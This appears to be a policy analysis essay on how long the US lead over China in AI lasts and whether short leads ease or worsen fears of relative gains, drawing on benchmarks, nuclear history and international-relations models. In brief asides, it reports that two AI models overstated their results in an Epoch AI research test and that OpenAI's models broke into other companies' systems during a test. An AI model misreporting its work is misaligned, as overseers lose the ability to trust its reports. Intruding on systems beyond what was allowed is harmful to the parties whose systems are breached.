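OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

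Doubling the agents' success rate makes research less than twice as fast. Suppose tasks of this kind take up half of a researcher's time, and the agents save all the time on those they complete. The researcher then has 77% of the old work left and finishes 1.3 times as fast. Experiments also need computing power, which agents don't provide, so in Tadepalli's model overall progress would be only about 15% faster. If followers gained nothing from agents, their lag would grow by about a month and a half each year.

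The effect could become much larger if agents did most of the research, because developers would then use computing power to run researchers as well as experiments. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Since research is hard to divide among many workers, he thinks the company's advantage would make its research only about 1.9 times as fast, assuming equally capable AI. A follower that had to discover everything itself would then fall almost six months further behind every year.

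Some Chinese companies are at a greater disadvantage than Parrack's ratio suggests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that in one year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Using agents heavily is also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days.

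Agents still show little sign of being able to invent the methods that would keep a leader ahead. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to develop a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also overstated their results. The test covered only one problem, so agents may be better at inventing other methods.

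Two newer models that already knew about the method did better, though they still didn't fully solve the task. They were in much the same position as a follower, which knows that a method works and has to reproduce it. If agents remain better at engineering than at invention, they may help followers copy methods as much as they help leaders discover them.

Followers can also use the leaders' models instead of relying on their own agents. A reader of Sentinel's newsletter noted that Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had been using OpenAI's and Google's models commercially. Parrack himself warns that distillation or the theft of weights and research secrets could wipe out much of an American lead overnight, however fast American research had become.

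Automated research therefore probably adds no more than a month or two to the lag in 2027. It would add more if agents began to invent important methods and the leading companies kept both the methods and their best models to themselves.

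## What a few months of lead are worth

The best models from a developer six months behind the leader can currently complete software tasks about a third as long as the leader's best models can. The leading state gains from that difference only if it uses its better models before its rival catches up and the results last afterward.

### From months to multiples

A follower that is m months behind has today what the leader had m months ago. If the capability doubles every d months, the leader's has doubled m/d times since then, so

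leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(m/d)

The formula only makes sense for measures with a true zero. The ECI has none, but METR's time horizon does because it is a length of time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and sets each of those tasks' length as the average time of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from a task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can handle, not how long the model works on them.

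The doubling time has become much shorter. METR (2026) gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025, while *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts it at 135 days, or 4.4 months, for 2025 alone. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it is now roughly 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

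The table shows how many times longer the leader's tasks are than the follower's.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

A constant lag therefore matters more when progress speeds up. If the leader's models can do 40-hour tasks, a follower six months behind can do tasks of about 13 hours, compared with 22 hours at the old doubling time. To reach 22 hours at the new pace, the follower would have to cut its lag to about three months.

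Halving the doubling time squares the advantage from a given lead, so further acceleration would matter a great deal. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times that rate.

The formula fits DeepSeek's updated R1, which was about seven months behind on METR's tasks in May 2025. At that year's doubling time, the formula predicts that the leader, o3, could complete tasks three times as long as R1 could. This matches the estimates, though they are so rough that the close match is partly luck.

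### What the multiple leaves out

Errors in METR's human completion times affect the ratio between two countries' time horizons less than they affect the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that shifts both countries' time horizons by the same factor cancels out of the ratio. If the 3.6-month doubling time is wrong by 10%, a six-month lead still makes the leader's time horizon between 2.9 and 3.6 times as long as the follower's.

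It is less clear what a threefold advantage means, because equal multiples can represent quite different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that those taking people from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

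The leader's advantage may also be smaller on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures. If the leader's and follower's figures were too high by the same factor, the ratio between them wouldn't change. But Naam also found that since June, task lengths inside OpenAI had grown much more slowly than the trend. If task lengths double more slowly on real work, the same lag gives the leader a smaller advantage.

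METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows more directly what four months can be worth. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The formula gives a 2.2-fold advantage in task length for four months. This was a small pilot with a single task, but a researcher who gets almost twice as much done has a real advantage for as long as the other side lacks the tool.

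### Adoption can take longer than the lead

A better model gives a state nothing until companies, agencies or armed forces use it, and that takes time on both sides:

lag in use = lag in capability + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

Suppose the leader is six months ahead but needs 24 months to build a new model into its logistics, while the follower needs 15. The follower will have a working system three months before the leader. If adoption takes years, differences in adoption speed can easily outweigh a lead of a few months.

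The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are useful in almost every industry. In his account, economic power goes to the country that spreads such a technology most widely, which need not be the one that invents it or dominates the newest industry. One of his cases is the United States before 1914. German companies dominated synthetic dyes, the high-technology industry of the day, but over decades American manufacturers went much further in using machine tools to make interchangeable parts. Ding credits the large number of ordinary mechanical engineers that American schools trained, and the common standards that let them apply the same methods in many industries.

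AI may spread faster, because a company can start using a new model on the day of its release, but making the model do a job reliably is harder. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its index, on its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. A firm that has to redesign its work around a model's weaknesses could easily spend six months doing so.

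Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at producing them. If he is right, the American lead over China may be larger than the lag between models suggests. The low revenue of Chinese AI companies fits his view, but revenue doesn't reflect much of the use of free Chinese models, so the evidence is mixed.

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that a military adopts an innovation quickly if it can afford the equipment and doesn't have to reorganise much to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required major reorganisation. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918, years ahead of any rival. But the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next two decades, and many admirals saw carriers mainly as support for battleships. Japan, which had started later and learned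 from British advisers, attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 with six carriers operating together, a force Britain had never matched.

The carrier case may overstate how slowly armed forces would adopt software, because carriers take years to build. An intelligence agency that already breaks into foreign networks could use a better model for that within days. But a navy that wanted to rely on AI to command its ships would have to change its training, chain of command and rules on who may fire. The lead is therefore worth most to organisations that can use a new model without changing much else.

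### The American nuclear leads

Even a lead in a usable weapon may bring limited gains, as the United States found after 1945. How long its nuclear leads lasted depends on what counts as a match, and the same is true of leads in AI.

| Achievement | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | July 16, 1945 | August 29, 1949 | 49 months |
| First hydrogen bomb test, counting a simpler Soviet design | November 1, 1952 | August 12, 1953 | 9 months |
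| First test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1, 1952 | November 22, 1955 | 37 months |
| First two-stage hydrogen bomb dropped from an aircraft | May 21, 1956 | November 22, 1955 | none (6 months behind) |

The United States gained the most from its atomic monopoly in the first month. It dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945, and Japan surrendered within days, though historians disagree about how much the bombs and the Soviet declaration of war each contributed. The Soviet Union could not reverse that outcome by building its own bomb later. The monopoly probably also made Western European governments more willing to rely on American protection.

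The American atomic monopoly did not give the United States control over Soviet policy. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. One reason is that the United States had few atomic bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948. The bombers it sent to Britain during the blockade weren't equipped to carry them. The monopoly also didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

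The American lead in hydrogen bombs brought less. The device the Americans tested in 1952 weighed about 80 tons and used refrigerated liquid fuel, so no aircraft could deliver it. By the time they had a practical weapon, in 1954, the Soviet Union had tested a simpler design of its own. The United States had avoided coming second, and the research led to warheads light enough for long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union soon had those as well.

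AI differs from the atomic bomb in several ways. Each bomb needed scarce plutonium or enriched uranium, so the United States still had roughly 300 bombs to the Soviet Union's five in 1950, a year after losing its monopoly. A developer that matches a rival's AI model can run as many copies as its chips allow. China's chip shortage may therefore preserve some of the American advantage after a Chinese model catches up.

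An older nuclear bomb could still deter an attack because it could destroy a city, but last year's AI model may offer little protection against this year's. American aircraft detected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within days, whereas a developer can use a new model internally for months without outsiders knowing. So a government may be less sure how long its lead in AI is, or whether it still has one.

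### Repairing software before attackers have the tools

Defenders can benefit permanently from a short lead, because a flaw they repair stays repaired after attackers get equally good models. The length of the lag, which UK AISI puts at four to seven months on cyber tasks, matters more to defenders than the multiple. A company has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and get customers to install it, and a faster model mainly speeds up the first two steps.

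How much time defenders have depends on when they get access. Members of the limited group that received Mythos Preview in April 2026 had about two months to look for flaws in their own software before the public could buy a comparable model. A hospital outside the group had to wait for others to send it fixes.

Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the new one. Some industrial and medical equipment goes years without an update. According to UK AISI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security as well as AI-enhanced defences. Basic measures such as keeping old machines off the internet help even when no repair exists.

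After OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems during a test, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to slow AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Spending the lead on safety

A leader can also slow down to make its own models safer. If the follower's pace doesn't change, a leader m months ahead gains at most m extra months before the follower overtakes it. Suppose a leader six months ahead drops to half speed. The follower catches up after a year, when the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in six months at its former pace. The leader has gained six extra months, the same as if it had stopped completely. Chinese progress partly depends on American models, so the lead might last somewhat longer.

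In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead.

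The delay probably set Anthropic back by much less than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start the January run with better methods than it had in November. Its competitors haven't stopped either, so the national lead may not shrink at all.

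A delay of two or three days does little to postpone dangerous AI. It is still worthwhile if the aim is to finish a particular job before training starts, because Anthropic gets six weeks of security work and loses only a few days of progress. Better security also protects the lead from theft.

Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic uses the time well. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company would have paused pretraining at this point in its normal cycle anyway. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, which a normal cycle wouldn't explain. After earlier, temporary slowdowns, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that companies still seemed to lack serious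 preventative controls and needed to use the extra time to build them.

Restricting how developers use new models would gain more time than delaying one training run. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

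Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. They disagree about how much time safety research needs, but on either estimate the United States would have to slow down for longer than its present lead allows, whether that lead is six months or nine.

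## Do short-lived leads weaken or strengthen relative-gains fears?

A short lead should reduce the fear that a rival will gain more from cooperation, provided the lead ends before a state can exploit it. If there is just enough time to exploit it, a short lead can make the fear worse, because the leading state has to act quickly or lose its chance. The two views differ mainly over how long states would need to exploit a lead in AI, which nobody has measured.

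### Grieco's formula

The fear of relative gains is central to realism, the school of international relations that starts from the absence of a world government. With nobody to protect them, states have to worry about how a stronger rival will treat them later. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), by the political scientist Joseph Grieco, used this idea against scholars who believed international institutions could bring about cooperation by making cheating harder. Grieco thought a state might refuse a deal over relative gains even if it was sure nobody would cheat.

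His formula for what a deal is worth to a state is

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's payoff and k is the state's sensitivity to a gap between them. Suppose a deal brings a state 10 units and its rival 12. If k is 0.5, the deal is worth 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 9, and the state signs. If k is 6, the deal is worth 10 − 6 × 2 = −2, and the state refuses despite the 10-unit gain. The state breaks even at k = 5. Grieco expected k to be above zero even between allies, and higher between enemies.

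Under the formula, if the rival handed over one unit, each side would get 11 and value the deal at 11, whatever its k. The fear of relative gains therefore blocks a deal only when states can't rebalance it. Rebalancing is hard with AI because neither government can know in advance how much its companies would gain from shared research or a common limit on training.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that Grieco's formula allows more cooperation than his written claim that a state will decline or limit its part in a deal if it expects its partner to gain more. In Lieshout's example, a state gains 25 units and its partner gains 60. At k = 0.7, the deal is still worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, so it should sign.

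Lieshout also objected that Grieco had left out what happens without a deal. A state may resent an ally's larger gain and still join the alliance if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. With AI, the alternative may be a dangerous race. If k is 6 and each side would lose five units in a race, refusing is worth −5 and the deal is worth −2, so the state should sign. But if the state would lose five units and its rival 10, refusing is worth −5 + 6 × 5 = 25. A state that is very sensitive to gaps may therefore choose a race that hurts it because the race hurts its rival more. An American official who expects China's chip shortage to put it at a disadvantage in a long race could reason this way.

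### When states care about gaps

Grieco's formula doesn't explain what makes k high or low. Powell (1991) argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* that a state's concern about gaps depends on the constraints it faces and isn't a fixed preference. A gap matters when a state can turn it into military force without unacceptable losses. A rival's extra gain is harmless if fighting would bring such heavy losses that nobody would attack, but the same states with the same aims will refuse the same deal if the losses would be low enough.

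For AI, this means asking what a state can do with a lead and what harm it would suffer by using it, as well as how large the lead is. Nuclear weapons make open war between the United States and China extremely destructive for both, which should keep k low. Powell's condition is easier to meet for hostile acts short of war, such as stealing secrets or disabling a power grid.

The number of states also matters. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) agreed that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but showed that it matters much less when there are more than two. One reason is that both partners in a deal gain more than the states outside it. In a simplified version of the example, a state compares its own gain with a weighted average of all other states' gains, and the outsiders gain nothing. If the rival gets 90%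 of the weight, the average is 10.8, and the deal is worth 5.2 instead of −2, even at k = 6.

Snidal thought fear of relative gains could still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. AI is close to that case, because only the United States and China have developers near the frontier. The cooperating states' advantage over outsiders would also shrink if their deal made AI safer for everyone, because outsiders would gain too.

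Grieco accepted neither argument. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), he objected that Snidal had assumed away the realist case instead of answering it, and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to be sensitive to gaps in gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that didn't depend on the disputed assumptions. But Grieco himself let k, a state's sensitivity to these gaps, vary with the relationship between the states, and it could also vary with how long an advantage lasts.

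### The case that short leads weaken the fear

A rival can do little harm with an advantage that disappears before the rival can use it. If a deal put China three months ahead in some field and its armed forces needed two years to reorganise around the new capability, American forces would have the same capability long before the reorganisation was finished. The argument may hold even for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think a race would be very dangerous, but they note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. They also cite James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find an enemy's submarines or build a perfect missile defence.

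Even a short lead can matter, because spies can exploit a better model within days. China has matched individual American models within months, but the best model at any time since 2023 has been American.

A defender of the argument can reply that a small lead gives only a small advantage at any moment, however often the leader renews it. This is convincing where earlier gains don't carry over, as in a contest to write better propaganda. It is less convincing where the leader uses its lead to steal data or gain hidden access to a network, because it keeps these after the follower has matched its model.

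Refusing to share a capability also achieves little if the follower will soon have it anyway. Suppose an American training method is worth two units of benefit a year to China, and Chinese developers would discover it themselves in six months. Sharing it now gives China one extra unit in total, because China would get the later benefits either way.

However, how soon the follower gets the capability depends partly on the leader's policy. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra said in July 2026 that the company was closing millions of accounts involved in distillation each week, according to Seth. If such measures lengthened the lag from six months to 18, sharing the method would give China three units instead of one. The claim that China will get the capability anyway therefore assumes that the restrictions fail.

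But many possible agreements would transfer hardly any capability. Two governments could set up a hotline for AI accidents or promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and neither would have to tell the other how to train a model. The follower's speed barely matters for these agreements, though it matters a great deal for joint research.

Short leads may also let a state recover from a bad deal. When an advantage lasts only months, the state that gains less can leave the deal and catch up before much damage is done, whereas one mistake could decide a rivalry if the advantage lasted for decades. Suppose the two-unit gap in the example builds up evenly over two years. A state that reviews the deal every six months will be only half a unit behind when it first has the chance to leave.

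China's record only partly supports this argument. When China has recovered from falling further behind, it has so far returned to a lag of about six months and never taken the lead. Its shortage of computing power has also lasted much longer than any one model's advantage. A state may also find it hard to leave a deal once its companies depend on shared research or imported chips.

Grieco's own theory partly answers the question. He describes states as "defensive positionalists", which mainly want to avoid losing ground, and a follower that keeps its lag steady has lost none. The chance to renegotiate can also delay an agreement. Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states which expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep an agreement, but also more reason to hold out for better terms before signing it.

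### The case that short leads strengthen the fear

Close rivals may take more risks than distant ones. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

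Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. To win, the second team has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is now the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to cut its safety that far as long as s(1 − e) is at least as large as s − Δ. The highest safety level at which the leader can keep its rival from overtaking is therefore

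s = Δ / e

with a maximum of 1. At e = 0.8, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. If the gap shrinks to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 75%. Halving the enmity at that gap brings it down to 50%. These gaps are in units of capability, so we can't put a lag of six months into the formula.

In this model, the team with the best performance always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its model includes a number called decisiveness, which sets how strongly performance determines the winner. At a decisiveness of 1, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning. At 50, the same lead gives more than 99%. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly increases the chance of winning.

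Emery-Xu and colleagues also compared races in which states know each other's capabilities with races in which each knows only its own. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger when decisiveness is low, so public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer, but when decisiveness is high, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

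Governments can learn from published lags how close they are to each other, so in a decisive race an accurate report of a short lag could increase the danger. One of the paper's historical examples is the space race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States gave its delayed satellite programme priority and launched its first satellite four months later. Wrong estimates can also cause a race. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built more of its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

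The models assume a race with a finish line and a valuable prize, which the optimists dispute. A lead that a follower erases in six months may not be worth much risk. The effect of a larger gap on safety also depends on how hostile the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But when enmity is high, a larger gap makes a race riskier, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of that work.

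Some experimental evidence also suggests that being behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The first finding is a reason to doubt that a longer American lead would make China more careful, although governments may behave differently from people playing a game.

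Leaders' behaviour depends less on whether AI has a finish line than on whether they believe it has one. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that holds this view will treat the race as decisive, even if each lead so far has lasted only months.

A leader that expects to lose its advantage may also want to use it while it lasts. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 units. The leader has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only 50% once its rival has caught up, and it would lose 15 units by fighting. Fighting now is worth 70 − 15 = 55 units, more than the 50 or so it could expect from a later bargain between equals. The leader has this incentive whenever the expected decline in its position, here 20 units, is larger than its losses from fighting. The rival could promise not to use its future strength, but nobody could enforce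 the promise.

Emery-Xu and colleagues credit Fearon (1995) with the idea that states may attack to prevent a shift in power. They also cite a 2016 model by Bas and Coe, in which the estimated time until a state finishes arming predicts preventive war better than the fact that it is arming. A rival believed to be six months from an important capability may therefore be in more danger of attack than one believed to be years away.

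This argument has two weaknesses when applied to the United States and China. The harm from a nuclear war would far outweigh any gains from a six-month lead. The American window also isn't clearly closing, because American developers have kept renewing their lead with new models.

However, by the same arithmetic, a much smaller expected loss is enough to justify sabotaging a data centre or cutting off chips if doing so sets the leader back one unit instead of 15. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) discusses the scenario *AI 2027*, in which states draw up plans to strike rival data centres and chip factories. A scenario can't show how likely such an attack is, but Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

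Cooperation might also speed up the follower, and the same amount of help uses up a larger share of a short lead. If joint research saves Chinese developers two months, the United States loses a ninth of an 18-month lead but a third of a six-month one. The leader can try to share only safety work, but the line between safety work and other AI research is unclear. A test that reveals where a model fails also shows its developer what to improve, and inspectors who verify a limit on training may learn how the other side trains its models.

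Finally, one of these leads might never end. If AI systems take over AI research, each generation could build a better successor more quickly than the last did. If capability doubled every month, a six-month lead would make the leader's systems 64 times as capable as the follower's. Rendall and colleagues take seriously the possibility that this "intelligence explosion" would give one state a decisive advantage. States usually have a reason to keep agreements because they will deal with each other again and can punish cheating. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a critique of the academic debate, observes that this reasoning fails once one side can eliminate the other.

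There is little sign of a permanent lead yet. AI agents are still much better at engineering than at inventing new training methods, and even the best inventions have to go through procurement and production. But a small chance of a very large loss can outweigh an ordinary gain. If a state would lose 1,000 units from permanent defeat, a 5% chance of defeat is an expected loss of 50, five times what the state gains from the deal in the example.

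That calculation would justify refusing almost any deal, so it matters how much the deal itself changes the chance of defeat. If signing raises that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss is one unit and the state should still sign. Refusing has dangers too. Rendall and colleagues argue that in a race to superintelligence people could lose control of the technology. The winning state would then have no advantage to exploit, so even a government that cares only about its rank has a reason to avoid such a race.

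### The time needed to exploit a lead

Much of the disagreement is about whether a lead lasts long enough for the leading state to turn it into something that harms its rival. If the lead ends first, the rival's fear has little basis. If the leading state needs much less time than the lead lasts, it can do most of the harm while it is still ahead.

The earlier example can include both. As an illustration only, suppose that k is 6 for a permanent lead and falls in proportion to the part of the lead that is left after preparations:

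k = 6 × (1 − T / L)

with k never below zero. The payoffs are still 10 and 12, so the deal is worth 10 − 2k. The table shows its value to the state that gains less, which fears what its rival could do with the difference.

| How long the lead lasts | Two weeks to exploit it | Three months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 months | −1 | 4 | 10 |
| 18 months | −1.7 | 0 | 6 |
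| permanently | −2 | −2 | −2 |

With these payoffs, the state refuses if its rival can exploit the lead in less than a sixth of the time it lasts, which is one month for a six-month lead. The 6 and the straight-line decline are invented, so the exact threshold means nothing. The more useful result is that the danger depends on how long the lead lasts compared with how long the rival needs to exploit it. A six-month lead is alarming if exploiting it takes two weeks, but harmless if it takes a year.

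The table covers only the state that fears exploitation. The leading state also faces a deadline, because it has to start exploiting its lead at least T before the lead ends. If exploitation takes three months, a leader with an 18-month lead has 15 months to decide, while one with a six-month lead has only three. Shortening the lead from 18 months to six thus raises the deal's value to the fearful state from 0 to 4, but leaves the leader less time to negotiate. If the lead shrinks below three months, the leader can no longer exploit it and has no reason to hurry.

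Short leads are therefore most dangerous when they last slightly longer than it takes to exploit them, and least dangerous when they are clearly too short to use. So agreement could be easier in some fields than in others, even when the lag is the same. Governments have good reason to protect even a small lead in breaking into networks, but a six-month lead should hardly affect a deal about how navies use AI.

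The illustration doesn't cover the case where the leading state keeps renewing its lead. For a use that needs only the best available model, such as espionage, L is the whole period in which one country stays ahead, rather than the few months before a rival matches a particular model. On that reading, a six-month lag is much less reassuring for China.

### What governments have done since R1

American restrictions on China began when the lead seemed long. The United States introduced its first controls on advanced chips in October 2022. Around that time, according to Chow, some experts thought the country was three years or more ahead. In 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches people at most mental work. Short leads can't have caused either decision.

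The pressure to move faster continued as Chinese models improved. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. The U.S. government was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. One security researcher told Axios that restricting the best American models could leave defenders less able to prepare for what was coming from China. On this view, a short lead is a reason to be less cautious with one's own models.

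On July 15, the day before Moonshot released Kimi K3, Anthropic called for tighter export controls to extend the U.S. lead. Congress was preparing bills to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The White House started an initiative to coordinate with AI companies on software vulnerabilities. Seth's report shows the United States both trying to lengthen a short lead and preparing for its end.

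A week later, Chow reported that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks, although by Epoch AI's scores it was still more than four months. The US government now had to decide how tightly to control access to American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to persuade other countries to adopt American technology. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." In November, the government extended its chip restrictions to overseas data centres.

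China has also moved to protect its technology. In October 2026, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. A government worried about relative gains might restrict exports, but it would have less reason to let its companies keep giving away strong models. The Chinese commerce ministry also said one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

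Direct cooperation has been modest, and the July talks in Chengdu about distillation ended without concrete Chinese commitments. Rendall and colleagues still think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American rush to get there first could push China into racing.

This record is compatible with both theories. A government might restrict exports to keep a long lead or because it fears losing a short one, and the United States has restricted them both when its lead was long and when it was short. Companies and officials also have other motives. Anthropic competes with the developers it wants to restrict, and a government may want to stop fraud or misuse regardless of the lag.

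The timing is also hard to interpret. By Epoch AI's scores, China's average lag grew between 2025 and 2026, while many officials and journalists believed it was shrinking. If American policy responded to the lag at all, it may have been responding to that belief rather than to the measured change. The record also omits deals that governments never proposed because they feared the other side would gain more.

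Comparing fields would be a better test. If these fears depend on how quickly a state can exploit a lead, the United States and China should find it easier to agree on slow-moving uses of AI, such as shared standards for medical systems, than on cyber tools with a similar lag. If they are equally unwilling to agree on both, the length of a lead probably has little to do with their fear. Researchers would need to measure the lag in each field and estimate how quickly a state could exploit an advantage there.
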